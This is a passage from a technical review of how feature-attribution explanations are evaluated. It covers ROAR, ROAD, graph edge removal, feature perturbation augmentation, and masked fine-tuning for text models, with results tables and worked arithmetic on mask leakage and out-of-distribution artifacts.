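|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIF and LIF, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MIF and LIF, original network | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Original and retrained, MIF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Original and retrained, LIF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With linear filling, the methods ranked in nearly the same order on the original and retrained networks for both datasets. Rong and colleagues conclude that testers can skip retraining. Evaluating one method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD and about 65 minutes with ROAR.

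This supports using ROAD to rank methods, but not to measure how much information they remove. With half the pixels filled in, the original network's accuracy was 45.6%, compared with 67.5% after retraining. The masked images evidently still disrupted the original network, but the rankings agreed because the disruption affected the eight methods similarly.

The claim about consistency is less well supported. On Food101, ROAD's MIF and LIF rankings had a correlation of −0.03, lower than when removed pixels were replaced with the average colour. Rong and colleagues point out that the curves there were very close together, so small differences could change the rankings. They also think perfect agreement may be undesirable, since one method might be better at finding irrelevant pixels than important ones.

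Infilling with a generative network concealed the masks even better than linear filling, so the two orders should have agreed more if leakage were the main cause of the inconsistency. But on CIFAR-10 the correlation was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. The network sometimes added patterns that weren't in the original picture, which may have distorted the rankings in another way.

ROAD doesn't remove the advantage for compact masks either. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons. By contrast, masking images independently of the explanation prevents mask leakage from arising.

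### Removing edges from graphs

*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) adapts ROAR to graph neural networks, which classify graphs such as molecules, where atoms are nodes and bonds are edges. An explanation gives each edge a score. Amara and colleagues delete the top-scoring share of edges from every graph, then fine-tune the original network on the reduced graphs instead of training a new one. The GInX score is one minus the resulting test accuracy, so a higher score indicates a better explanation.

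They checked the procedure on artificial graphs whose class depends on whether they contain a small grid or a house-shaped group of nodes. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when they used the worst possible ranking, which removes the irrelevant edges first. After fine-tuning, accuracy didn't fall under that ranking, but it dropped sharply once they had removed the top 10% of edges under the correct ranking.

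The results on six datasets resemble Hooker and colleagues'. Random deletion removed more informative edges than several established methods did, including integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. However, on all but one of the datasets with a known explanation, random deletion lowered accuracy about as much as deleting edges by the correct ranking. Amara and colleagues suggest that removing a few of the informative edges causes most of the accuracy loss, and that random deletion also breaks correlations between edges. A test that barely separates a correct explanation from a random one is of little use for judging the methods in between.

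How the edges were removed also mattered. When Amara and colleagues kept the edges but set their weights to zero, accuracy fell by roughly a tenth as much as when they deleted the edges. They think the network could still learn from the masked edges, much as an image classifier can learn from visible holes. Because retraining takes a lot of computation, they propose using GInX-Eval to check other measures and supposedly correct explanations, but not for routine use.

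### What can be said for ROAR

Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection that ROAR tests a different network. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, especially compared with random masking, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been irrelevant or redundant. On this view, a good ROAR score is stronger evidence for a map than a bad score is against it, so the positive finding about squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad is more secure than the finding that gradients are no better than chance. But the random rectangles weaken even the positive finding until someone compares these methods with equally compact masks.

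ROAR is better suited to questions about the data. A medical researcher may want to know which parts of a scan contain information about a disease, regardless of which network uses it. If accuracy stays high after masking and retraining, the remaining pixels contain enough information for a diagnosis, provided the shape of the mask doesn't reveal it. Redundancy between pixels is part of what the researcher wants to know, so it isn't a source of error here.

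Despite their criticisms, Song and colleagues advise researchers to keep using ROAR and ROAD with caution, and to report how fragmented each attribution method's masks are alongside the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still include ROAR-style retraining in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, together with measures of faithfulness and checks of whether maps respond to changes in the network. They argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to its assumptions, and recommend that researchers state them.

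## Training once on randomly masked images

ROAR leaks information because it uses the attribution map under test to choose which pixels to remove from each training image. Feature perturbation augmentation (FPA), which Brocki and Chung proposed in 2023, also trains a network on masked images but chooses the masks at random, so their shapes can't encode the class. A tester trains one network per dataset, then uses it for every attribution method and every percentage of masked pixels.

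### How FPA masks the training images

During training, a network processes its images in small groups called mini-batches. FPA leaves some mini-batches intact and masks every image in the others, as follows:

1. Draw one masking rate for the whole mini-batch, anywhere between zero and a fixed maximum.
2. Go through each image pixel by pixel and set each pixel to zero with a probability equal to that rate.
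3. At some of the pixels, zero a whole square that has its corner there. The side length is random, up to a fixed maximum.

| Setting | ImageNet and Food101 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mini-batches masked | 50% | 50% |
| Highest rate for single pixels | 30% | 25% |
| Probability of starting a square | 1% | 10% |
| Longest side of a square | 10 pixels | 3 pixels |

Brocki and Chung chose these settings as a compromise between accuracy and robustness to masking. They tried several masking rates and shares of mini-batches on Food101 and CIFAR-10, but lacked the computing resources to vary the squares too or to repeat the search on ImageNet. They call the design heuristic and say it is neither unique nor optimal. In general, training should use the same kind of perturbation as the test, so a tester who plans to blur pixels should train on partly blurred images.

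Brocki and Chung rescaled ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so zero is a medium grey rather than black. On Food101, zero is the average colour of the training images. Both colours are common in photographs, so a network can't always tell a hidden pixel from a visible one of the same colour. FPA therefore only partly satisfies a condition of Jethani and colleagues' proof, which is that the network must be able to recognise missing features.

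### How it differs from random erasing

FPA resembles random erasing, which Zhong, Zheng and colleagues introduced in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) to improve ordinary classification. It leaves half of the training images intact and, in each of the others, fills one rectangle covering 2% to 40% of the image with random pixel values. Random erasing reduced the error rate of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 5.17% to 4.31%. When random values covered half of each test image, the network's error rate was 56.36%, compared with 75.04% after ordinary training.

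Changing scattered pixels during training lowered accuracy, unlike changing a rectangle, which raised it. When Zhong and colleagues replaced individual pixels with random values, the error rate rose to 5.38% with 1% of the pixels replaced and to 6.52% with 40%. Scattered changes damage fine detail across the whole picture instead of leaving everything outside a rectangle sharp. FPA has to include scattered pixels anyway because many attribution maps produce scattered masks.

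For comparison, Brocki and Chung also trained a network with random erasing on each dataset. In the perturbation tests with signed maps, its LIF curves fell steeply from the start, like those of the ordinary network. Training with one large rectangle evidently didn't prepare it for many small holes, which supports the argument that training masks must resemble test masks. But random erasing normally uses random values instead of zeros, so the replacement value may explain part of the difference.

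### The loss of accuracy on intact images

FPA slightly reduced accuracy on intact images, while random erasing had almost no effect.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | FPA | Random erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| Food101 | 83.5% | 81.5% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 92.7% | 93.1% |

Brocki and Chung measured these accuracies on the images they used for the perturbation tests, 5,000 each for ImageNet and Food101. The FPA network made about 75 more errors on ImageNet and about 100 more on Food101. On CIFAR-10, it made about 30 more errors on 10,000 images, which could easily be chance.

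Masking whole mini-batches may contribute to the loss of accuracy. During training, a ResNet rescales its internal signals using averages over the current mini-batch, but afterwards it uses stored averages. With FPA, the stored averages combine intact and masked mini-batches, so they don't fit either kind exactly. Masking half the images in each mini-batch would avoid this mismatch, because every mini-batch would then contain the same mixture. Brocki and Chung attribute the loss of accuracy to a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, but think better settings could reduce it.

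### Larger areas between the curves

Brocki and Chung computed new attribution maps for each trained network and ran the perturbation test on that network. The table gives the areas between the LIF and MIF curves, multiplied by 100. Larger values indicate higher fidelity, and the 95% confidence intervals are at most ±1.0.

| Attribution map | Food101, ordinary | Food101, FPA | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, FPA |
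|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed vanilla gradient | 8.7 | 66.0 | 8.0 | 47.0 |
| Signed integrated gradients | 11.6 | 67.7 | 14.0 | 59.6 |
| Signed SmoothGrad | 30.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 80.5 |
| Unsigned vanilla gradient | 15.5 | 24.8 | 5.6 | 16.9 |
| Unsigned integrated gradients | 22.6 | 29.4 | 21.9 | 34.9 |
| Unsigned SmoothGrad | 22.2 | 28.9 | 18.5 | 35.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 | 27.9 | 41.1 |

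The signed maps improved far more than the unsigned ones. On Food101, the unsigned version of integrated gradients scored about twice as high as the signed version with the ordinary network, but less than half as high with the FPA network. The same reversal occurred on ImageNet, where FPA raised the score of signed integrated gradients from 15.9 to 61.8 and left the unsigned version at 29.2.

For unsigned maps, FPA changed the conclusions much less. Squared SmoothGrad was the best unsigned map and the unsigned vanilla gradient the worst on all three datasets, with or without FPA. On Food101, the gap between the best and worst unsigned maps in the table shrank from 15.7 to 6.5, so the test separated them less clearly after training. The gap didn't shrink on CIFAR-10.

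The gradient methods also beat a random order on all three datasets, contrary to Hooker and colleagues' results with ROAR. The disagreement doesn't depend on FPA, since every map in the table also beat a random order on the ordinary networks.

The confidence intervals apparently describe variation between test images for one trained network per condition. They wouldn't include variation between random seeds, which could affect outputs on masked images. The largest improvements, of 39 to 57 points, are too big to dismiss for this reason, but differences of a few points between methods might not recur with another seed.

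### A logit that rises as pixels disappear

With ordinary training, the LIF curves fell from the start, even for signed maps. With FPA, the curves for signed maps rose while negative pixels were being masked, then fell. Hiding the ball in the four-patch photograph likewise raised the dog logit. Brocki and Chung saw no such rise with unsigned maps or a random order.

They suggest that artifacts conceal this rise in the ordinary network. Suppose removing some counter-evidence raises the logit by 1.0, while the artifact from the masked pixels lowers it by 1.5. The tester sees a fall of 0.5. If training reduces the artifact's effect to 0.3, the same mask produces a rise of 0.7.

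Brocki and Chung also use this result to defend the way signed maps often alternate between positive and negative scores from one pixel to the next. They argue that the signs may be correct, whereas other researchers had usually blamed the attribution methods for getting them wrong. In Brocki and Chung's account, the network uses the object as a whole, but neighbouring pixels provide evidence both for and against the class.

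They illustrate this with a photograph of beef tartare. About 2% of the pixels had strongly positive scores and another 2% had strongly negative ones, and most of the pixels in both groups were on the food. Masking the strongly negative pixels raised the logit, and masking the strongly positive ones lowered it. They warn against forcing explanations to match human expectations, because networks may reach their answers in very different ways than people do.

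If the signs were random errors, masking the negative pixels wouldn't consistently raise the logit. The rise is therefore good evidence that the signs predict how turning a pixel grey changes the FPA network's logit, but it doesn't establish whether those pixels contained evidence against beef tartare.

Suppose part of a network detects edges by subtracting the brightness of one pixel, *q*, from that of its neighbour, *p*. In a smooth area of the photograph, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.7, so the output is 0.1. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gives *p* a score of 0.8 and *q* a score of −0.7. When the tester sets *q* to zero, the output rises by 0.7, as *q*'s score predicts. But the mask has created an edge where the photograph had almost none. If edges raise the logit for the class, the logit also rises, and that entire rise is an artifact.

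FPA trains a network on images with many isolated grey pixels, so the network has probably learned to respond less to edges of this kind. But the training masks hid *p* as often as *q*, so small responses cancelled out. A test that follows a signed map first hides mostly pixels like *q*, which all push the output in the same direction, so the small responses can add up.

### Signed maps as a search for effective masks

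The example reflects a general relationship between signed gradient maps and this particular test. Setting a pixel of value *x* to zero changes it by −*x*. If the output responds in a straight line, the change in the output is

change in output ≈ −(gradient × *x*)

This is the pixel's score in the signed vanilla gradient map with the sign reversed. The map therefore estimates the effect of replacing a pixel with zero, which is what the test measures. As far as the gradient can predict, the best way to raise the logit is to mask the pixels with the most negative scores first, and the best way to lower it is to start with the most positive.

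Adversarial attacks often use the gradient in the same way, to find the small changes that move the output most. Brocki and Chung mention the argument that some attribution methods do well in perturbation tests because they in effect construct adversarial examples. FPA trains the network only on random masks, which almost never match the masks the gradient would select. Robustness to random masks therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to masks that exploit the network, like those Fong and Vedaldi found.

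Adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to mislead it, would address this weakness more directly. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) mentions studies that combine adversarial training or attacks with the evaluation of explanations. For FPA, the tester could search for the most damaging masks during training and also train the network on images masked that way. But those masks would depend on the image, so the tester would have to check them for mask leakage.

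The straight-line formula also suggests a different reason for the large improvements. An ordinary network's output may change so irregularly as pixels are greyed out that its gradient is a poor guide to the effect of masking many of them. Training on masked images could make this change smoother and closer to a straight line. Signed gradient maps would then predict the test result well, and their areas would grow.

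This isn't necessarily a competing explanation, because irregular reactions to grey pixels are themselves artifacts. But it means the area could grow because gradients describe the new network better than they described the old one. The old maps might have described the old network poorly, in which case their low scores were accurate.

### What a larger area can show

FPA changed both the maps and the network that scored them, so the improvement has several possible sources. There are four combinations of map and test network:

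| | Tested on the ordinary network | Tested on the FPA network |
|---|---|---|
| Maps of the ordinary network | Reported | Not reported |
| Maps of the FPA network | Not reported | Reported |

For example, signed integrated gradients on Food101 scored 11.6 with ordinary maps on the ordinary network and 67.7 with FPA maps on the FPA network. If the ordinary maps also scored close to 67.7 on the FPA network, that would suggest that they were sound and that artifacts had lowered their score on the ordinary network. If they scored close to 11.6, the FPA maps must differ considerably from the ordinary ones, perhaps because the two networks use different evidence or because the FPA network has more regular gradients. Brocki and Chung have published their code and trained networks, so others could test the missing combinations without training anything.

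*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) includes a test of this kind with a different method, DiET. DiET's maps also generally beat gradient-based maps when the test used the baseline network. To tell whether a poor score comes from a wrong map or from a network that handles masks badly, the paper also runs the test on maps known to be correct. Brocki and Chung had no correct maps for their photographs, so they couldn't check whether FPA made better maps score higher than worse ones.

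The area between the two curves is also a poor measure of artifacts, because an artifact that lowers both curves equally doesn't change it. So neither the almost unchanged score for squared SmoothGrad on Food101 nor a larger score for another map shows whether FPA reduced artifacts.

The height of the random-order curve is more informative because random masking doesn't involve an attribution map. If that curve falls more slowly after FPA, the new network handles random masks better. Measuring the remaining artifact would still require knowing what the network should output given only the visible pixels.

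Brocki and Chung divide each logit by its value for the intact image, which also makes it harder to compare two networks. Adding the same number to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but alters these ratios. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 14, 12 and 11, but a fall of 2 in the highest logit is 50% of its value in the first case and 14% in the second. The areas therefore depend partly on the overall level of each network's logits, so an increase from 11.6 to 67.7 doesn't mean that fidelity is nearly six times higher. Rankings of maps for one network are less affected, because every map's curves start from the same intact logits.

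The rising LIF curve shows that the class's logit increases, but its probability may fall at the same time. Plotting the probability as well would show whether masking negative pixels makes the network more confident in the class.

### How much of the test the training masks cover

FPA can be expected to correct the network's outputs only for masks like those in training. The published settings determine what share of an image the training masks hide, but Brocki and Chung's text and printed algorithm place the squares differently. In the text, squares start only at pixels already selected for masking, while in the algorithm they can start at any pixel.

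The following percentages are arithmetic from the settings, not figures that Brocki and Chung report. On ImageNet and Food101, the side of a square is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, so the average area is

(1² + 2² + … + 10²) / 10 = 38.5 pixels

At the highest rate, FPA selects 30% of the pixels. If 1% of these start a square, squares start at 0.3% of all pixels, and each pixel lies under an average of 0.003 × 38.5 = 0.116 squares. The chance that a pixel lies under no square is *e* to the power of −0.116, or 0.89. The chance that it is not masked individually is 0.70, so about 0.70 × 0.89 = 0.62 of the pixels stay visible. FPA then masks about 38% of the image.

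If squares can start at any pixel, a pixel lies under 0.01 × 38.5 = 0.385 squares on average and has a 0.68 chance of lying under none. The visible share is then 0.70 × 0.68 = 0.48, so FPA masks about 52%. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures are about a third and just over half.

These are maximum rates, and most masked mini-batches have a smaller share of their pixels masked. Individual images rarely differ much from the rate for their mini-batch. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels and, at the highest rate, contains at least 150 squares on average, so chance changes the masked share by only about one percentage point. The network therefore practically never trains on an image with 70% of its pixels masked, whichever version Brocki and Chung used. Their test curves extend beyond the range of the training masks, where the result depends on how well the network generalises.

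The algorithm's version would also leave a gap at low masking levels. Even when the rate for single pixels is close to zero, the squares alone would cover about 32% of each masked image. The network would be trained on intact images and images with 32% to 52% of their pixels masked, but hardly any in between. The LIF logits begin to rise within this gap. The text's version can mask anywhere from zero to 38% of the pixels, which covers the start of the curves much better.

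Coverage also depends on the shape of the masks. The largest square is 10 × 10 pixels, or 0.2% of a 224 × 224 image. Overlapping squares can form larger holes, but random masking would almost never produce one that covers an entire plate of food. Masking the top 20% of a map that highlights the plate creates such a hole. Maps with scattered high scores produce masks closer to those in training, so FPA may reduce their artifacts more, which could bias comparisons between attribution methods.

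The Food101 results are compatible with such a bias. Squared SmoothGrad, which Hooker and colleagues found tends to remove whole objects, gained only 0.1, while the other unsigned maps in the table gained 6.7 to 9.3. However, squared SmoothGrad gained 13.2 on CIFAR-10, where a 3 × 3 square covers a larger share of the picture. The two experiments use different networks, datasets and settings, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of shape. Repeating the training and the test with squares of several sizes would show whether the ranking depends on size.

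Tests can avoid the range that training doesn't cover by masking no more than about 35% of the pixels. The area would then measure only how well a map identifies the most and least important pixels, and would ignore the order of those ranked in between. But the original network's outputs for heavily masked images are unreliable anyway.

### Claims and later use

Brocki and Chung vary in how strongly they describe the result. In the paper's highlights, they write that FPA removes perturbation artifacts, but in the discussion of the curves they write that training removed them or at least strongly reduced them. In the abstract of an earlier workshop version, they wrote only that their experiments suggest FPA makes the networks more robust against perturbations. The workshop wording fits the evidence best, because the experiments show a large change in how networks respond to zeroed pixels but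 don't measure how much of the artifact remains.

No independent group seems to have published a replication of the experiments on photographs. Turbé and colleagues took a similar approach to time series, such as sensor recordings, by adding altered examples to the training data. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* concludes that this solves both the distribution shift and the need for repeated retraining. That conclusion is too general, because it depends on whether the training alterations cover those in the test. The work also uses different data and fidelity measures, so it supports the idea behind FPA but doesn't confirm its results.

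For text, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* proposes adapting existing models so that testers can measure faithfulness directly, without ROAR-style retraining. A catalogue of evaluation measures from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists training with random masks as a variant of the perturbation test. It cites Jethani and colleagues' work for the caveat that this training, though it increases stability, may reduce fidelity.

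## Experiments that match training masks to test masks more closely

FPA's training masks cover only part of the range its test uses. Three other procedures choose training masks to suit a particular test. Two are for text: Hase and colleagues' counterfactual training, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's masked fine-tuning (*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*). The third is for photographs. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) match the training masks to the test masks exactly in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*.

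| | Counterfactual training | Masked fine-tuning | Single-patch deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden in training | 50%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the tokens | Any share of the tokens | One of 16 patches |
| Hidden in the test | 5% to 95% of the tokens | 10% to 100% of the tokens, in steps of 10% | One of 16 patches |
| What determines the mask's position in the test | The explanation | The explanation | A fixed grid |

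### Counterfactual training: robustness and accuracy

Hase and colleagues measured how counterfactual training changes a network's response to missing words by training BERT on the sentence pairs of SNLI. They trained ten networks for each of four removal methods, omitting marginalisation because it would have made training too slow. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and compared the drop in accuracy with that of ordinary networks. Counterfactual training reduced the drop by up to 22.9 percentage points. The largest remaining difference they report between removal methods was 2.23 points, between attention masking and the zero vector with 80% of the tokens removed.

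The 22.9-point figure comes from one task and one type of network, and the test masks were random, like the training masks. Hase and colleagues also drew ten masks per text and counted the majority prediction, which hides some of the erratic responses to individual masks. A perturbation test instead runs the network on the one mask that the explanation selects.

They measured the effect on explanation scores using six datasets: SNLI, SST-2 (film reviews), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), FEVER (checking claims against documents), Evidence Inference (reports of medical trials) and MultiRC (reading comprehension). They trained ten ordinary and ten counterfactually trained BERT networks on each dataset and scored the explanations on 500 texts.

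The next table includes scores for random search, a simple explanation method that tries about 1,000 random masks for each text and keeps the best-scoring one. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, and both are in percentage points. A negative sufficiency means the network's confidence rose when only the chosen tokens remained.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, retrained | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, retrained | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, retrained |
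|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.8% | 85.1% | 87.4 | 84.6 | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| BoolQ | 74.2% | 73.8% | 55.8 | 31.6 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| FEVER | 89.7% | 89.7% | 32.5 | 18.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.8% | 57.4% | 42.8 | 26.5 | −17.1 | −12.7 |
| SST-2 | 92.9% | 92.4% | 56.1 | 49.0 | −0.9 | 2.7 |
| MultiRC | 69.0% | 67.8% | 35.3 | 22.2 | −7.4 | −6.0 |

The average loss of 0.7 points in accuracy comes mostly from Evidence Inference and MultiRC. Hase and colleagues report each accuracy for whichever of ten networks did best on separate validation texts.

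### Why the explanation scores got worse

Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, most of all on BoolQ, where it dropped from 55.78 to 31.62. Hase and colleagues conclude that the old scores were too high, not that the retrained networks are harder to explain. They argue that when masked texts are unfamiliar to a network, it is easier to find a set of words that sends the network's confidence to 0 or 1.

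A search over masks keeps only the most extreme output, so random errors inflate its result. Suppose hiding any five words of a text should lower the probability by 0.30, and the network's errors on masked texts are random, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The largest of 1,000 independent errors is typically about 3.2 standard deviations, so the best of 1,000 masks lowers the probability by about 0.62. If training reduces the standard deviation to 0.02, the best mask lowers it by about 0.36, even though the words matter as much as before.

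The sufficiency scores on SNLI are the clearest sign of such artifacts. An SNLI text has about 24 tokens, so keeping 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them leaves roughly 2, 3, 5 or 12. Averaged over these four levels, the ordinary network was slightly more confident with the selected tokens than with the full text. Two or three words are occasionally enough to show how a text's two sentences are related, but they should rarely make a network as confident as the full text does. After counterfactual training, the network's confidence was 15.4 points lower with the selected tokens than with the full text.

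Hase and colleagues tried every possible mask on the 500 shortest SST-2 texts, which ruled out a less effective search as the reason for the retrained networks' worse scores on those texts. With retraining, the best achievable comprehensiveness still fell from 56.29 to 49.26, and the best achievable sufficiency worsened from −0.91 to 2.68.

Sufficiency also improved for integrated gradients, which doesn't search through masks, on all five datasets for which Hase and colleagues report it. For example, it went from 43.76 to 32.91 on SNLI and from 20.78 to 9.05 on BoolQ. This fits their account, since erratic outputs help a method that can choose among 1,000 masks but harm a method like integrated gradients that has no such choice.

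However, the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients, which involves no search, fell on four of those five datasets. Part of the fall therefore seems to occur because the retrained network makes better use of the remaining words. The 24-point fall for random search on BoolQ probably comes from both this change and weaker artifacts, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The comprehensiveness test removes 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, but the network trains only on intact texts and on copies missing at least 50%, so training doesn't cover the three lower levels. The sufficiency test keeps exactly the shares of tokens kept in training, so its results are better evidence of what matched training does.

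Some explanation methods changed rank after counterfactual training. LIME moved from seventh to fourth of eight for sufficiency on SNLI, and random search fell from second to fourth for comprehensiveness on BoolQ. Parallel local search, Hase and colleagues' own method, came first on nearly every dataset both before and after training. It starts from ten random masks, repeatedly swaps a hidden token with a visible one, and keeps each swap that improves the score. Hase and colleagues consider it safe to optimise the scores this way after counterfactual training. But the training masks are random, so a search might still find unusual masks that the network handles badly.

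### Training on the masks that explanations choose

To match the two sets of masks exactly, Hase and colleagues would have had to run the explanation method on every training text. They estimated that this could multiply the number of passes through the network by up to 1,000. To reduce the computation, they tried using real explanations only in the last epoch (one full pass through the training data). But the explanations could change with every update to the network, so the training masks kept changing too. The resulting scores were sometimes close to those of ordinary networks. Hase and colleagues took this as a sign that networks trained this way were less robust than those trained with random masks. Masks from real explanations could also leak the class, as they do in ROAR.

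Hase and colleagues objected to unfamiliar inputs mainly because the random seed influences the scores. Their results don't show how far training reduced that influence, because their confidence intervals combine variation between texts with variation between the ten seeds. For parallel local search on SNLI, the interval for comprehensiveness narrowed from ±2.55 to ±1.45, while the interval for sufficiency widened from ±1.07 to ±1.38. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee training removes the seed's influence.

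### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues extend training to all masking rates. For half of the texts in each mini-batch, their masked fine-tuning draws a rate between 0% and 100% and gives each token that probability of being replaced by the mask token. It leaves the other half intact. FPA instead alternates between intact and masked mini-batches, which Madsen and colleagues avoid because they think it can make training unstable.

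Drawing a new rate for each text spreads the masks evenly over all amounts. In a text of *n* tokens, the probability of hiding exactly *k* of them is

1 / (*n* + 1)

for every *k* from 0 to *n*. For a text of 24 tokens, each number of hidden tokens has a probability of 4%. With a fixed rate of one half, as in EVAL-X, the network would almost never train on a text with only two tokens hidden or only two visible.

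Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets, with five seeds each. Averaged over the runs that converged, the networks lost no accuracy on intact texts compared with ordinary fine-tuning. They needed roughly twice as many epochs. Training the larger version was also unstable in up to three of the five runs on two sets of artificial reasoning questions, bAbI-2 and bAbI-3. When Madsen and colleagues masked every training text instead of half, accuracy on intact texts fell and unstable runs became frequent.

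The correct behaviour on masked text is known in one case. When every token is hidden, the only information left is the text's length, so a network should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class, which is right for 62% of the questions in BoolQ, for example. Networks with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, which is a clear artifact because no evidence remained that could have misled them. After masked fine-tuning, the networks matched the baseline. This confirms that training corrected the last point of the curve, but the accuracy to expect on partly masked texts is unknown.

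### A statistical test for unfamiliar inputs

For partly masked texts, Madsen and colleagues use MaSF, a test that other researchers developed for image classifiers. It checks whether a masked text produces unusual values inside the network, as follows:

1. Run the network on validation texts, masked at random as in training. For each of the numbers that a layer computes per token, record the highest value in each text.
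2. Do the same for a test text whose mask follows an explanation. For each of these values, calculate a p-value from the share of validation texts with a more extreme one.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer, then across layers, to get one p-value for the text.
4. Combine the p-values of all test texts.

A network computes thousands of values per text, and some will be unusual by chance, so the combination rules correct for this. Simes's method, which MaSF uses within layers, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of p-values, divides it by its rank and takes the smallest result. For p-values of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.60, the results are 0.03, 0.30 and 0.60, so the combined value is 0.03. A result below 0.05 counts as evidence that the masked texts are out-of-distribution.

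Madsen and colleagues ran the test separately for the masks that each explanation method selected. Only the networks with masked fine-tuning passed consistently, though the contrast with ordinary fine-tuning was less clear on BoolQ. The researchers suspect that BoolQ's 7,542 training texts were too few to make the ordinarily fine-tuned network forget the mask token, which it had learned in its initial training on general text.

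On a few datasets, including bAbI-2, the networks with masked fine-tuning failed the test when every token was masked. Madsen and colleagues attribute these failures to the test, because fully masked texts are rare among the validation texts that define what is normal. By the formula above, a text of 99 tokens has only a 1% chance of being fully masked. The networks also classified fully masked texts as well as the baseline requires, so their answers were sensible even though MaSF flagged their internal values as unusual.

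A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The test assumes that the masked texts are in-distribution and checks for evidence against this, so finding none doesn't prove the assumption. Madsen and colleagues say this too, and recommend checking with several different tests. MaSF can evidently detect the large shift that masking causes in ordinary networks, but it may not detect a small one, particularly because it examines each internal value separately before combining the results. It could miss a text whose internal values are each normal but unusual in combination.

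MaSF doesn't examine the network's output. A masked text could produce familiar internal values and still receive a wrong probability, since a network can make errors even on familiar inputs.

### What masked fine-tuning does to explanation scores

Madsen and colleagues score an explanation by masking the 10% of tokens it ranks highest, computing a new explanation for the masked text, and repeating until every token is masked. Recomputing the explanation helps with redundancy, because a word may become important only after another word is masked. The score is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for masking tokens in random order. Madsen and colleagues don't report these scores for ordinary networks because they consider such scores invalid, so the experiment can't show whether masked fine-tuning changed the ranking of explanation methods.

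Explanation methods that use masking did best. Leave-one-out masks one token at a time and records the change in the output. For RoBERTa-base on the SST-2 film reviews, it scored 51.6, compared with 31.8 for signed integrated gradients and 12.2 for the plain gradient. Masking methods have an advantage similar to that of random search, because they measure how the network responds to the same replacement that the test uses.

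The signed product of the input and the gradient scored −3.7, worse than a random order, and was also worse than random on at least six other datasets. The corresponding image map did very well after FPA, where the test sets pixels to zero and the product estimates the effect of that change. For text, the product estimates the effect of a zero vector, but the test inserts a mask token. This mismatch may explain part of the poor result, but it can't explain all of it, because integrated gradients also started from a zero vector and did much better.

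### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues mask one patch at a time instead of masking in order of importance. To compute their in-domain single-deletion score, they divide a photograph into 16 patches, fill one with zeros (the average colour, after the usual rescaling) and record how far the logit of the correct class falls. They restore the patch and repeat this for the other 15. They add up the attribution scores within each patch and compute the Spearman rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls. The score is the average correlation over the ImageNet validation images. It is 1 if the attribution maps always rank the patches correctly and about 0 if they rank them at random.

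In the four-patch photograph, removing only the face changes the dog logit by −6, only the legs by −3, only the grass by 0, and only the ball by +1. The correct map ranks the patches in that order and scores 1. The poor map, which swaps the face and the grass, scores 0.2.

The correlation depends only on how the falls within one image rank by size, so doubling all of a network's logits leaves the score unchanged. Hesse and colleagues can therefore compare different networks, which is difficult with the areas that Brocki and Chung calculate.

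Before the test, the network is trained for another 30 epochs, with one of the 16 patches deleted at random from half of the images. On average, out of every 32 training images, 16 are intact and each patch is missing from one. The test has the same proportions because it compares the intact image with each of the 16 masked versions. This training took about seven hours for a ResNet-50.

The masks can't leak the class, and the proof is short. The information that a mask *M* reveals about the class *C* is

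I(*C*; *M*) = H(*M*) − H(*M* | *C*)

where H(*M*) is the uncertainty about the mask and H(*M* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. Here, the mask is "none" with probability 1/2 and each patch with probability 1/32, which gives an uncertainty of 3 bits. The patch is chosen at random, so knowing that a picture shows a dog leaves the uncertainty at 3 bits and the difference is zero.

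FPA and the two text procedures also train on random masks, so the same proof applies to them. But they test the network on masks that follow an explanation and therefore depend on the content of the input. In Hesse and colleagues' test, every photograph receives the same 16 masks regardless of the attribution map, so the training masks can match the test masks exactly.

### How accuracy changed

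Hesse and colleagues checked the effect of the training by measuring accuracy on intact images and on the same images without the patch whose deletion was most damaging.

| Network | Intact, before | Intact, after | Worst patch deleted, before | Worst patch deleted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.12% | 76.92% | 41.94% | 53.97% |
| VGG-16 | 71.59% | 72.07% | 36.39% | 46.31% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.43% | 82.74% | 57.92% | 64.55% |
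| BagNet-33 | 64.21% | 68.37% | 47.36% | 55.21% |

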